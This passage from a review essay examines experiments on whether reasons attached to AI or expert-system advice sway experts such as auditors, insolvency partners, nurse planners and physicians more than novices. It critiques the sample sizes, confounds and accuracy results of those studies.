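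In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) recruited 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena to read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The doctors received a diagnosis and then a written explanation from what they believed was an AI system. The diagnoses were staged so that 70 per cent were correct, and a cardiologist had written the explanations. Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or partly irrelevant, all of them on cases of medium or high difficulty. The doctors rated each explanation for comprehensibility, appropriateness and usefulness, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a quality score.

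Doctors who gave the explanations higher scores also trusted AI more at the end of the session (a rank correlation of 0.71) and changed their diagnoses more often (0.57). These correlations don't show that the explanations changed their minds, because the measure of changed diagnoses covers the influence of the system's whole output, including the bare diagnosis. A doctor who found the system impressive might have changed her mind because of the diagnosis alone and then given the explanation a high score.

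The ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation was sound. Doctors scored correct explanations only slightly higher than wrong ones, a difference well within chance, even though "appropriateness" explicitly included whether the explanation was plausible and correct. With only 20 cases, the study could have missed a real difference, though probably not a large one. Residents' trust in AI rose significantly over the session but specialists' did not, the opposite of what one would expect if checking reasons increased trust among experts in particular.

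Experts say they would refuse an answer if they found a fault in its reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and ranked answers by how willing they would be to rely on them. They preferred o3's reasoning in 265 cases, and in 153 of those (57.7 per cent) they also ranked its answer first. In the 50 cases where they rejected the reasoning as circular or invented, they ranked the answer first only once. Because the same physician made both judgements, confirmation bias may explain part of the link between them.

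Some experts outside medicine have similar preferences. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers rated their trust in a code-checking tool significantly higher when it gave full explanations than when it gave none.

### Words and behaviour in nurse scheduling

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports what experts said about explanations, where they looked and which advice they accepted. The 16 participants, all from one hospital, were 12 ward managers or deputies, who draw up shift plans, and four registered nurses. They worked on a plan for an invented ward of 22 nurses, using a program that suggested changes such as giving a nurse a day off when an early shift had too many staff.

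Each participant saw six suggestions with explanations and six without, in an order that the researchers varied, and accepted or declined each one. Comparing each planner's decisions with and without explanations removes the differences between trusting and sceptical planners, which would otherwise obscure the result in so small a group. The explanations were very short, and one read, in translation, "reduction of overstaffing, reduction of understaffing".

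| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of seven (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of looking time spent on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time spent on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

In interviews a few minutes after the task, 11 participants, most of whom draw up such plans for a living, called the explanations meaningful and useful. Several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet the explanations had barely changed how many suggestions the participants accepted, and their answers to a trust questionnaire did not change measurably either.

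Only the eye-tracking and the acceptance counts record behaviour, and the eye movements are harder to interpret. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations replaced independent checking, since participants looked relatively less at the plan, where they could have tested the advice. They compare this with research on explanations that reassure people despite having no real content. They may be right, but the screen with explanations also had more text to read, which would raise the share of time spent looking at the advice even if everyone checked just as carefully. The study did not score the suggestions as good or bad, so it can't show whether anyone missed an error.

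Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a useful effect. If each person's two totals correlated at 0.5, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change would run from about 0.8 fewer accepted suggestions to 0.9 more. The upper end is a rise of 15 percentage points, which a hospital would notice. Participants already accepted about three quarters of the suggestions without reasons, which left limited room for an increase, and three of them never noticed the explanations. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't affect acceptance, but better evidence that praise for explanations doesn't predict decisions, which Nagendran and colleagues also found among intensive-care doctors.

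The same study also suggests that experts don't welcome every kind of information that might help them judge a machine. The researchers added shaded bands to the program's forecasts of staffing needs to show how uncertain they were. Average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of seven, and most comments about the bands were neutral or negative. Many participants misread them, taking the highest band, rather than the widest, to mark the most uncertain day. One experienced planner saw little use in a program that shows its uncertainty, though knowing which forecasts are uncertain can help planners decide which advice to check first.

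### What a stated preference is evidence for

Surveys are reasonable evidence about whether doctors want a decision aid at all. If doctors keep asking for explanations, a hospital that buys a system without them should expect complaints, and perhaps that nobody will use it. Surveys are weaker evidence about whether a doctor will follow the aid for a particular patient. That depends on the patient, the advice and what the doctor already thinks, and a general question about explanations covers none of these.

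Experts may also want reasons for purposes other than deciding for themselves. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), physicians discussed designs for a tool that recommends drugs. They wanted it to help them explain a recommendation to patients, for instance with a diagram of the patient's data. They also worried about how a court would treat the tool's advice in a malpractice case, and asked for contact details of people who could independently validate it. Almost all wanted to keep consulting a colleague and recording what the two had agreed, even when they already agreed with the tool.

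An explanation could be valuable to these physicians even if it didn't change what they prescribe. Asking them what they want is a good way to learn what they need in order to answer for a decision, but it can't show whether the reasons change that decision.

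## Experiments comparing experts with novices

If reasons persuade experts because experts can check them, they should do more for a senior auditor than for a trainee. A full test needs experts with and without reasons, and novices with and without reasons. The researcher then compares two changes:

(experts' acceptance with reasons − without reasons) − (novices' acceptance with reasons − without reasons)

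In an invented example, reasons raise experts' acceptance of machine advice from 40 to 55 per cent and novices' from 85 to 95 per cent. The increase is 5 percentage points larger for experts. However, novices can gain at most 15 points, and reasons remove two thirds of their refusals but only a quarter of the experts'. When novices accept much more advice to begin with, a modest difference can therefore make either group seem more affected, depending on how the researcher measures the effect.

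Most experiments on the subject lack at least one of these groups. The classic one, with auditors, had no novices.

### Ye and Johnson's auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to judge the conclusions of a simulated expert system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, describes the method. The researchers wrote the system's output as an audit diagnosis of an invented medical products company. The auditors all had more than six years' experience. They rated how strongly they believed six conclusions, chose a trace, a justification or a strategy explanation to read, and rated their belief again.

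Explanations made the conclusions more believable, and justifications had the strongest effect. The participants preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time reading them. Since they also spent a good deal of time on traces, reading time alone probably doesn't explain why justifications had a stronger effect. Toulmin's model of argument would predict this result, because a justification supplies the general rule that a trace leaves out.

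The design doesn't rule out other causes. Everyone who rated a conclusion twice saw an explanation in between, so some of the rise could have come from thinking about the conclusion for longer. That wouldn't explain why justifications did better than traces, but the auditors' freedom to choose which type of explanation they saw might. Auditors who already found a conclusion plausible may have asked for a justification, while those who doubted it may have asked for a trace.

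Twenty people is also a small sample. Even when each person is compared with themselves, an experiment this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is at least about two thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the changes vary between people. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

Ye and Johnson measured auditors' belief in a conclusion rather than their acceptance of it, since nobody had to sign an audit opinion. A rise in belief also doesn't show that the auditors' judgment improved, because an equally fluent justification might have raised belief in a wrong conclusion just as much.

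Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Fok and Weld's theory predicts that explanations will do little to improve decisions in such fields. Both can be right, because an explanation can persuade people without making their decisions more accurate. An auditor can test parts of a justification, for instance by confirming an overdraft, without being able to confirm the conclusion. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that good arguments persuade experienced auditors, but only weak evidence that auditors are persuaded because they check them.

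### Persuasion without checking

In another experiment from 1995, described in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Swinney studied whether explaining a conclusion is enough to make people believe it. Swinney gave 41 professional auditors a hypothetical audit case in which an expert system had assessed whether a reserve against loan losses was adequate. The auditors didn't use the system, but received printouts of its conclusions and explanations. Swinney compared the effect of these explanations with that of explanations the auditors wrote themselves.

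This comparison addresses a gap in Ye and Johnson's design. An auditor who writes her own explanation of the system's conclusion gets no new evidence from the machine. If writing it makes her agree more, the likely cause is the effort of imagining how the conclusion could be true. Swinney was concerned that a favourable assessment would make auditors less sceptical and so weaken the audit. An auditor who accepts that a reserve is adequate may stop looking for problems, whereas one who accepts that it is inadequate has a reason to keep looking. But Swinney did not test how good the explanations were, so the study can't show whether auditors would respond more to a sound explanation than to a poor one.

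The wording of an explanation can also affect acceptance. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) tested this with 116 business students in Turkey in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system). Each student saw 30 graphs of past values, with a forecast of the next value and a range that should contain it 95 per cent of the time. All the students received the same forecasts, but the explanations were either short or long, and either confident or tentative. The researchers measured acceptance by how little the students changed the forecasts.

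Long and confident explanations made students more willing to accept the forecast ranges. The students may have had good reason to respond to length, since a longer explanation can contain more information. Their response to confidence is harder to justify, because the forecasts were no better when the explanations were worded more confidently. Gönül and colleagues also describe an earlier forecasting experiment in which acceptance rose with both technical explanations, which resembled traces, and managerial ones, which resembled justifications. Justifications may therefore have less of an advantage outside auditing, or with people who know less about the task.

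The students were novices, and extra text might sway professionals less. *Tell Me More?*, a 2022 conference paper, examined how auditors use evidence from specialists when they evaluate complex estimates. The specialist was either a person or a system, and explained its methods and assumptions in more or less detail. The auditors were biased against the system when it gave little detail, but with more detail they relied more on the system's evidence and less on the human specialist's.

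The auditors relied less on the human specialist when they were given more detail, which suggests that they were thinking about the content. If detail were merely reassuring, it should have increased their reliance on both specialists. The paper concludes that detail led them to judge the evidence instead of its source. This is stronger support than Ye and Johnson's result for the idea that experts check the reasons they are given, but the study had no novice group, so it can't show that professional experience was responsible.

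### Insolvency partners and their junior staff

Ye also compared ten expert auditors with ten novices. Groups that small give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which would put the average expert ahead of roughly nine in ten novices. Arnold and colleagues (2006) studied 146 insolvency professionals, who deal with companies in financial distress. Sixty-four were partners or managers, and 82 were senior or staff-level employees, whom the researchers treated as novices. Groups of this size give the same chance of detecting a difference of just under half a standard deviation.

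They also used a working system instead of a simulation. According to the University of Melbourne's *Insolvency & Intelligent Systems Research* page, the research programme began with INSOLVE, a program that represented how expert practitioners decide the future of a distressed company. In the 2006 experiment, the professionals used a system of this kind to complete a complex judgement task. It gave what the researchers called feedforward explanations, which described how the facts of a case relate to one another while the professionals were entering information, and feedback explanations, which explained the recommendation after it was made.

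Junior staff opened more feedforward explanations than partners and managers did, and made more use of definitions and explanations of how to begin the problem. Partners and managers opened more feedback explanations and preferred procedural knowledge, or how to carry out the task. For example, a junior employee might look up what counts as a secured debt, while a partner might ask how the system got from the debts to a recommendation to liquidate.

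Professionals were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. The more feedback explanations the experts used, the more they followed it. This is the strongest evidence in the expert-system research for the popular claim, because the experts looked at reasons for a specific recommendation, as people would to check it, and then tended to accept it.

But the experts chose how many feedback explanations to open, and that choice could produce the same pattern even if the explanations had no effect. Suppose 50 of 100 experts lean towards the recommendation and the other 50 lean against it. Forty of those in favour open the explanations, perhaps to document a decision they expect to make, but only ten of those against do. Whether or not they read the explanations, 90 per cent of those in favour follow the recommendation, as do 20 per cent of those against.

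| | Opened the reasons | Did not open them |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards the recommendation | 40 experts, 36 follow | 10 experts, 9 follow |
| Leaned against it | 10 experts, 2 follow | 40 experts, 8 follow |
| Share who follow | 76% | 34% |

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people want explanations when something looks wrong. If the experts who opened the reasons were mainly those who disagreed with the recommendation, the reasons may have had a larger effect than the one measured. To find out, researchers would have to choose at random which experts see the reasons.

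If a program is modelled on expert practitioners, a partner who reads its reasons may recognise her own way of thinking and accept the advice because it matches her view, without testing it. Across the Melbourne experiments, novices who used an intelligent system did not perform as well as experts, even though they followed it more often.

### Experts' lower trust in advice

Experts often start out less willing to take a machine's advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite 2019 work by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters preferred algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Experts' acceptance therefore has more room to rise when they are given reasons, but this finding doesn't show that it would.

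*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) used chess to examine how expertise relates to people's trust in an AI decision aid that explains its advice. The researchers built such an aid, observed people using it in an online experiment, and surveyed them. They found that people with more expertise trusted the aid less, and concluded that explanations may be overrated for users with little expertise but are vital for those with a lot.

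That conclusion needs evidence that adding explanations changes experts' behaviour more than novices', which is the comparison in the formula. The finding about trust is not enough, because experts could trust an aid less than novices do whether explanations help them greatly or not at all. If both groups received explanations, lower trust among the experts could even suggest the opposite, that the explanations did not persuade them.

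Whether explanations would help also depends on why experts distrust the machine. A strong chess player may distrust a suggested move because she can't see its purpose. If the program shows the likely replies, she can check the move by playing them through in her head. A beginner would struggle to do this, so the explanation should help the expert more. But if she distrusts the program because she expects to find a better move herself, she has little reason to read its explanation.

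Chess is also an unusual test of appropriate reliance, because the best programs play far better than any person, and few professionals work with a decision aid that is so reliably superior. An expert who insists on understanding each recommended move before playing it would often do worse than a novice who simply accepts the recommendations.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

Wolczynski and colleagues instead tested whether giving confident people less advice would make them more receptive. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the results of the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or allocating investments. For each decision, they chose an option, saw a message from the AI, and could then change their choice. Nobody learned whether the choices or the advice had been right.

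In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the third to sixth decisions, chosen at random. This group's instructions said that the AI gave advice when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same conditions. The AI always recommended a good option that differed from the participant's first choice, so accepting its advice meant switching.

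The researchers classed participants as experts if their self-rated financial skill was in the top 30 per cent. The table shows how often participants switched in the last two decisions.

| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding some advice raised later acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among self-rated experts. It lowered acceptance by 5.3 points among the others, but that drop could be due to chance. If self-rated skill made no difference to the effect, a gap at least this large between the two groups would appear less than 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.016).

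Both groups received reasons with the advice, so the experiment did not test the effect of giving reasons. An AI model wrote the advice, which set out the relevant financial principles before recommending an option. When the AI always gave advice, self-rated experts switched from their first choice only about half as often as the others, although the advice was always sound. Their odds of switching were about a third of the others' after controlling for factors including confidence, response times and the quality of the first choice.

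Some of these refusals did no harm, because each problem had two good answers and a person who had already chosen one lost nothing by rejecting the other. Refusals mattered when the person's first choice was poor. In those cases, self-rated experts who were always advised accepted 56.7 per cent of the advice early in the session and 41.4 per cent later. Among self-rated experts in the group that was sometimes left without advice, acceptance went from 60.6 per cent before the AI first withheld advice to 67.2 per cent afterwards. These figures come from only 182 answers, and the decline in the always-advised group could be chance (p = 0.082). If it is real, withholding some advice mainly stopped self-rated experts from losing interest.

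Wolczynski and colleagues think evaluating advice is tiring for people who already have a firm view. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), while the others reported no difference. But the researchers estimated that lower effort accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15.1-point rise. They also measured effort after the decisions, so people who had accepted more advice may have remembered the task as easier.

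Giving experts more reasons may not always persuade them, because reading the reasons takes effort. A professional who sees a reasoned argument on every case may soon stop reading them, even if each argument would have proved sound if checked.

However, participants rated their own expertise, and the researchers say that their label doesn't imply professional credentials. When they replaced these ratings with measures of how often participants' first choices were good, the effect of withholding advice no longer differed by skill. Confidence rather than ability seems to have mattered in this experiment. A tax adviser or an accountant usually has both confidence and ability, and may be quicker to see that a recommendation is sound. The results could apply to overconfident professionals, but they don't show how skilled professionals would respond to reasons they can judge.

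### Whether reasons help experts more

On this evidence, reasons can persuade experts, but nobody has shown that they persuade experts more than novices. Ye and Johnson did not test novices, and Wolczynski and colleagues gave everyone reasons. Arnold and colleagues tested both groups with and without explanations. Their most striking result was that experts who read more feedback explanations followed more advice, but the experts chose which explanations to open, so reading them may not have caused the difference.

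There is also evidence that less experienced people can gain more. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that doctors who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably from correct advice with explanations. They may have had more to gain from good advice, whether or not it came with reasons.

Expertise probably has two opposite effects. An experienced auditor is better able to test a reason than a trainee, but she is also more likely to have made up her mind already and may not bother to read the reason. Which effect is stronger will depend on the task and on how often the advice surprises her. The claim that experts respond more strongly to checkable reasons is plausible, but it will remain unproven until researchers randomly assign both experts and novices to see reasons or not, and include some wrong advice.

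## Experiments with doctors

Medical researchers have often given doctors the same advice with and without reasons, a comparison that most studies of auditors lacked. Their results are mixed, partly because some reasons are much easier to check than others.

### Dosing advice in intensive care

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues ran an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors who had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor sat at a computer and prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one condition, the doctors saw only the case. In the other three, they also saw either the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's suggestion with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

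The AI's suggestions changed what doctors prescribed, but adding reasons had no measurable further effect. Doctors who saw a suggestion prescribed hourly fluid doses that differed by 90 ml on average from those of doctors who saw only the case. When the suggestion came with reasons, the difference was 85 ml. For the blood pressure drug, the difference was the same with or without reasons. Doctors spent about as long on each patient when they were given reasons as when they were not.

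No doctor prescribed a dose before seeing the advice, so the researchers compared different doctors' doses for the same patient. They counted differences in either direction, which shows how far prescriptions moved but not how many doctors adopted the suggestion. The differences varied widely, with standard deviations of 83 and 60 ml, so the study could have missed a small effect of the reasons. The researchers also raise the possibility that the suggestion alone had already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion.

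This experiment is a weak test of the claim about checking, because feature importance gives a doctor little to check. She can confirm that the patient's lactate is high, but she can't tell from the list whether the high lactate raised or lowered the suggested dose of fluid, or why that dose is better than one half as large. In Toulmin's terms, she has data but no warrant connecting them to the dose. Someone who believes that experts respond to checkable reasons would expect such a list to have little effect, so the result is consistent with that belief. It counts against the simpler belief that any reason will raise acceptance.

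Several doctors commented that the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. A doctor who thinks so has, in a loose sense, checked the reason and found it unconvincing, and she may move away from the advice. If other doctors found their lists reassuring and moved towards the advice, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Nagendran and colleagues point to a difficulty for designers. An AI may be useful because it finds patterns that doctors can't see, but doctors are unlikely to find unfamiliar patterns persuasive.

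### Marks on X-rays and photographs of throats

A mark on an image is easier to check, because the doctor can look at the marked place. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the 2023 experiment mentioned earlier, 222 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays. Some were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and some also had marks showing where the problem was. The researchers analysed only six X-rays, because one showed no abnormality to mark and another lost its marks through a technical fault.

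All the advice was correct, so a correct diagnosis also counted as accepting the advice. The marks raised the share of correct diagnoses by 5.7 percentage points among the non-specialists and by 3.4 points among the radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant, which is why the title mentions non-specialists. But the gains differ by only 2.3 points, and the main analysis did not test whether that difference was real. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably too. The experiment is fair evidence that doctors accept more correct advice when they can see what it refers to, but it does not support the idea that this works better on specialists.

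Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, reported a much larger rise in agreement. They asked 121 people who treat patients remotely to decide whether a patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection, from a short description and a photograph of the throat. Forty-eight were physicians and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, and then four others using a mock AI that was always right. Participants agreed with the score in 42 per cent of cases and with the AI in 63 to 76 per cent, depending on the kind of support it displayed.

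This rise can't show that reasons increased agreement, because nobody saw the AI's verdict without some kind of support. The patients and the form of the advice also differed. The AI's verdict was "positive" or "negative", while the score gave patients who had strep throat only an 11 to 17 per cent probability of having it. A clinician who concluded from that figure that the patient probably didn't have strep throat was reasoning sensibly, but the researchers counted her as disagreeing with the score.

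It is more useful to compare the groups that used the AI. One group saw only general accuracy figures for the AI and for the usual laboratory test, which is the closest this experiment came to advice without reasons. Its members agreed with the AI in 69 per cent of cases. Agreement was 63 per cent in the group that saw a bar chart of features such as redness and pus, and 76 per cent in the group that saw photographs of similar throats. Neither figure differs reliably from 69 per cent, but the gap between 63 and 76 per cent is too large to put down to chance.

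Clinicians who agreed with the AI did not always act on its assessment. For patients who did not have strep throat, clinicians who used the score recommended a laboratory test in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for those who saw the AI's bar chart. They also reported less trust in the AI than in the score, although they agreed with the AI more often.

### Heat maps from biased models

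The machine was always right in both of those experiments. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, instead gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read vignettes about patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One model, for example, was biased towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the participants also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model most.

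Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Advice from an unbiased model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps offset about a fifth of the lost accuracy at best, and this difference of roughly two points could be due to chance.

The biased models' mistakes should have been easy to catch, because their heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Fok and Weld say an explanation can expose this kind of obvious mistake. But a clinician has to know what a heat map means before she can see that it looks wrong, and she may suppose that the model has noticed something she can't see. Nagendran and colleagues cite a similar result for a tool that recommended psychiatric drugs, where deliberately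 poor advice misled clinicians even when it came with explanations.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of reason, rather than comparing reasons with none. They gave 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. "Local" explanations marked the relevant area on the patient's own X-ray. "Global" explanations showed typical X-rays of other patients with the suggested disease. A doctor can check a local explanation by looking at the marked area, but with a global one she has to find the resemblance herself.

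When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8 per cent of cases correctly with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones, as expected if they used the local explanations to check the advice. But such checking should also have helped them when the advice was wrong, and they then diagnosed only 23.6 per cent of cases correctly with local explanations and 26.1 per cent with global ones. They also took less time to agree with advice that came with local explanations, whether or not it was right. It seems more likely that the local explanations let them see quickly what the AI meant, and that many did not go on to test the advice.

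These experiments used mock-ups or image classifiers from before 2025. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems, but doctors may well respond to wrong advice from current systems in much the same way.

### Skin lesions

A heat map shows a dermatologist which part of an image influenced the machine's decision, but not which feature in that part. If it highlights the lower left of a mole and she finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the machine used that feature, though it may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark on the skin. To address this problem, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a program that looks for features dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least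 two of these features. It also names each one and outlines it on the image, which makes its explanations among the easiest in this research for an expert to check.

In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of moles and melanomas in three phases, first without AI, then with an AI program's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and reasons. Adding the reasons raised their agreement with the program from 77.1 to 79.5 per cent, a small but probably real increase. When the program was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent. That increase could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. Adding the reasons hardly changed the clinicians' accuracy, which went from 72.3 to 73.2 per cent.

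Trust and confidence rose much more than agreement did. The clinicians' ratings of trust in the program's decisions went up by 17.5 per cent and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3 per cent. All the clinicians saw diagnoses without explanations first, so growing familiarity with the program may account for some of these increases.

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trust a machine more when its reasons match their own. In the first phase the clinicians had marked the features behind their own diagnoses, so the researchers could measure how much the two sets of reasons overlapped. Among images where clinician and program agreed on the diagnosis, more overlap was associated with more trust, but the correlation was only 0.087, which accounts for less than one per cent of the variation in trust. Trust differed far more by whether they agreed on the diagnosis, averaging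 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the program and 4.80 when she didn't.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more accuracy from the reasons (a correlation of 0.2). Those who said they rarely used it became less accurate. This is one of the few results in medicine that favour the idea that reasons work better on experts, but the follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did not replicate it. In that study, 76 dermatologists were right 79.9 per cent of the time with plain advice and 82.7 per cent with explained advice. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. According to the study's 2024 preprint, experience did not predict who gained (a correlation of −0.08 among 61 dermatologists).

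In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 153 primary care doctors to four groups. All the doctors saw the AI's prediction and a confidence figure. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can read images. The doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. The AI was right in 79 per cent of cases on average. A further 320 medical students did the same task, and 623 members of the public did an easier one, telling melanomas from harmless moles.

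| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public, prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Public, with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The figures are changes in participants' accuracy after they saw the advice. Written explanations made members of the public follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Based on these figures, they would be more accurate with written explanations than with bare predictions if the AI was right in more than about 58 per cent of cases, but an AI's accuracy on a particular kind of patient is often unknown.

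The doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, however, the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with the explanation. It is safer to conclude that the reasons did not help the doctors' accuracy than that they harmed it. The quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists had scored, made no difference to accuracy either, although it should have if the doctors were checking them.

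Xu and colleagues describe the doctors as resilient, because wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. But before they saw any advice, the diagnosis the doctors listed first was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one is no less accurate than before, so accuracy doesn't show how often this happened. The comparison with students is more informative, because they did the same task and more of them were right only when the AI was. Still, the doctors' caution made them less accurate than they could have been. With AI, the diagnosis they listed first was right about 33 per cent of the time, so they put the AI's answer first in at most four in ten of the cases where it was right, though they often included it among their three diagnoses.

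Some doctors gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice, and others saw the advice first. Seeing it first increased the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. That is about four people, because the 153 doctors were spread over eight conditions. Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. His experiment is good evidence that written explanations can mislead beginners. The benefit to experts is less clear, though doctors who read the explanations did have a better sense of which of their diagnoses were right.

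### Brain scans

An experiment on brain scans offers better evidence about reasons that doctors can check. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 people to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and marks on the scan. The results appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, and that the AI was right on 80 per cent of the scans.

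The marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance most on difficult scans that contained a bleed. This fits Fok and Weld's theory fairly well. A small bleed is hard to find but may be easy to recognise once a mark points to it, like the drawn route through a maze. If a scan contains no bleed, no mark can prove that, so the reader still has to search the whole scan. The marks did not save time, perhaps because readers used them to check the machine's decisions.

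Yesil reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no advice. A reader who was right 80 per cent of the time without advice would be right about 88 per cent of the time with it. The figure of 1.84 includes the effect of the prediction itself, so it overstates what the marks contributed.

Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting right advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was usually right. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, rejecting a tenth of the right advice causes four errors, while accepting three tenths of the wrong advice causes three. In a hospital with a less accurate AI, the reverse could be true. The study also reports only that the marks reduced under-reliance, not that they helped anyone catch the AI's mistakes.

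### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

A language model can give reasons in words, as a colleague would, which should give a doctor more to check than a mark or a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested such explanations in 2026 with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The advice was either a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

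Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right most often, by 12.2 percentage points over those without AI, 7.2 points over those with short answers and 9.7 points over those with lists. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was right.

GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of 20 diagnoses right, compared with 15 when it gave short answers. If nine in ten radiologists accept a right answer, one extra right answer in 20 could raise their accuracy by as much as 4.5 percentage points. The researchers allowed for this in a further analysis, and the step-by-step group was still more accurate. But when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong, the difference between step-by-step reasoning and short answers was no longer clear.

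The acceptance figures fit the researchers' account less well than the accuracy figures do. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent of the time with short answers. When both were right, they accepted it 90.8 and 90.1 per cent of the time. The two groups differed by more than one percentage point only when GPT-4 gave a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation, which radiologists accepted 94.0 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2 per cent of the time with short answers.

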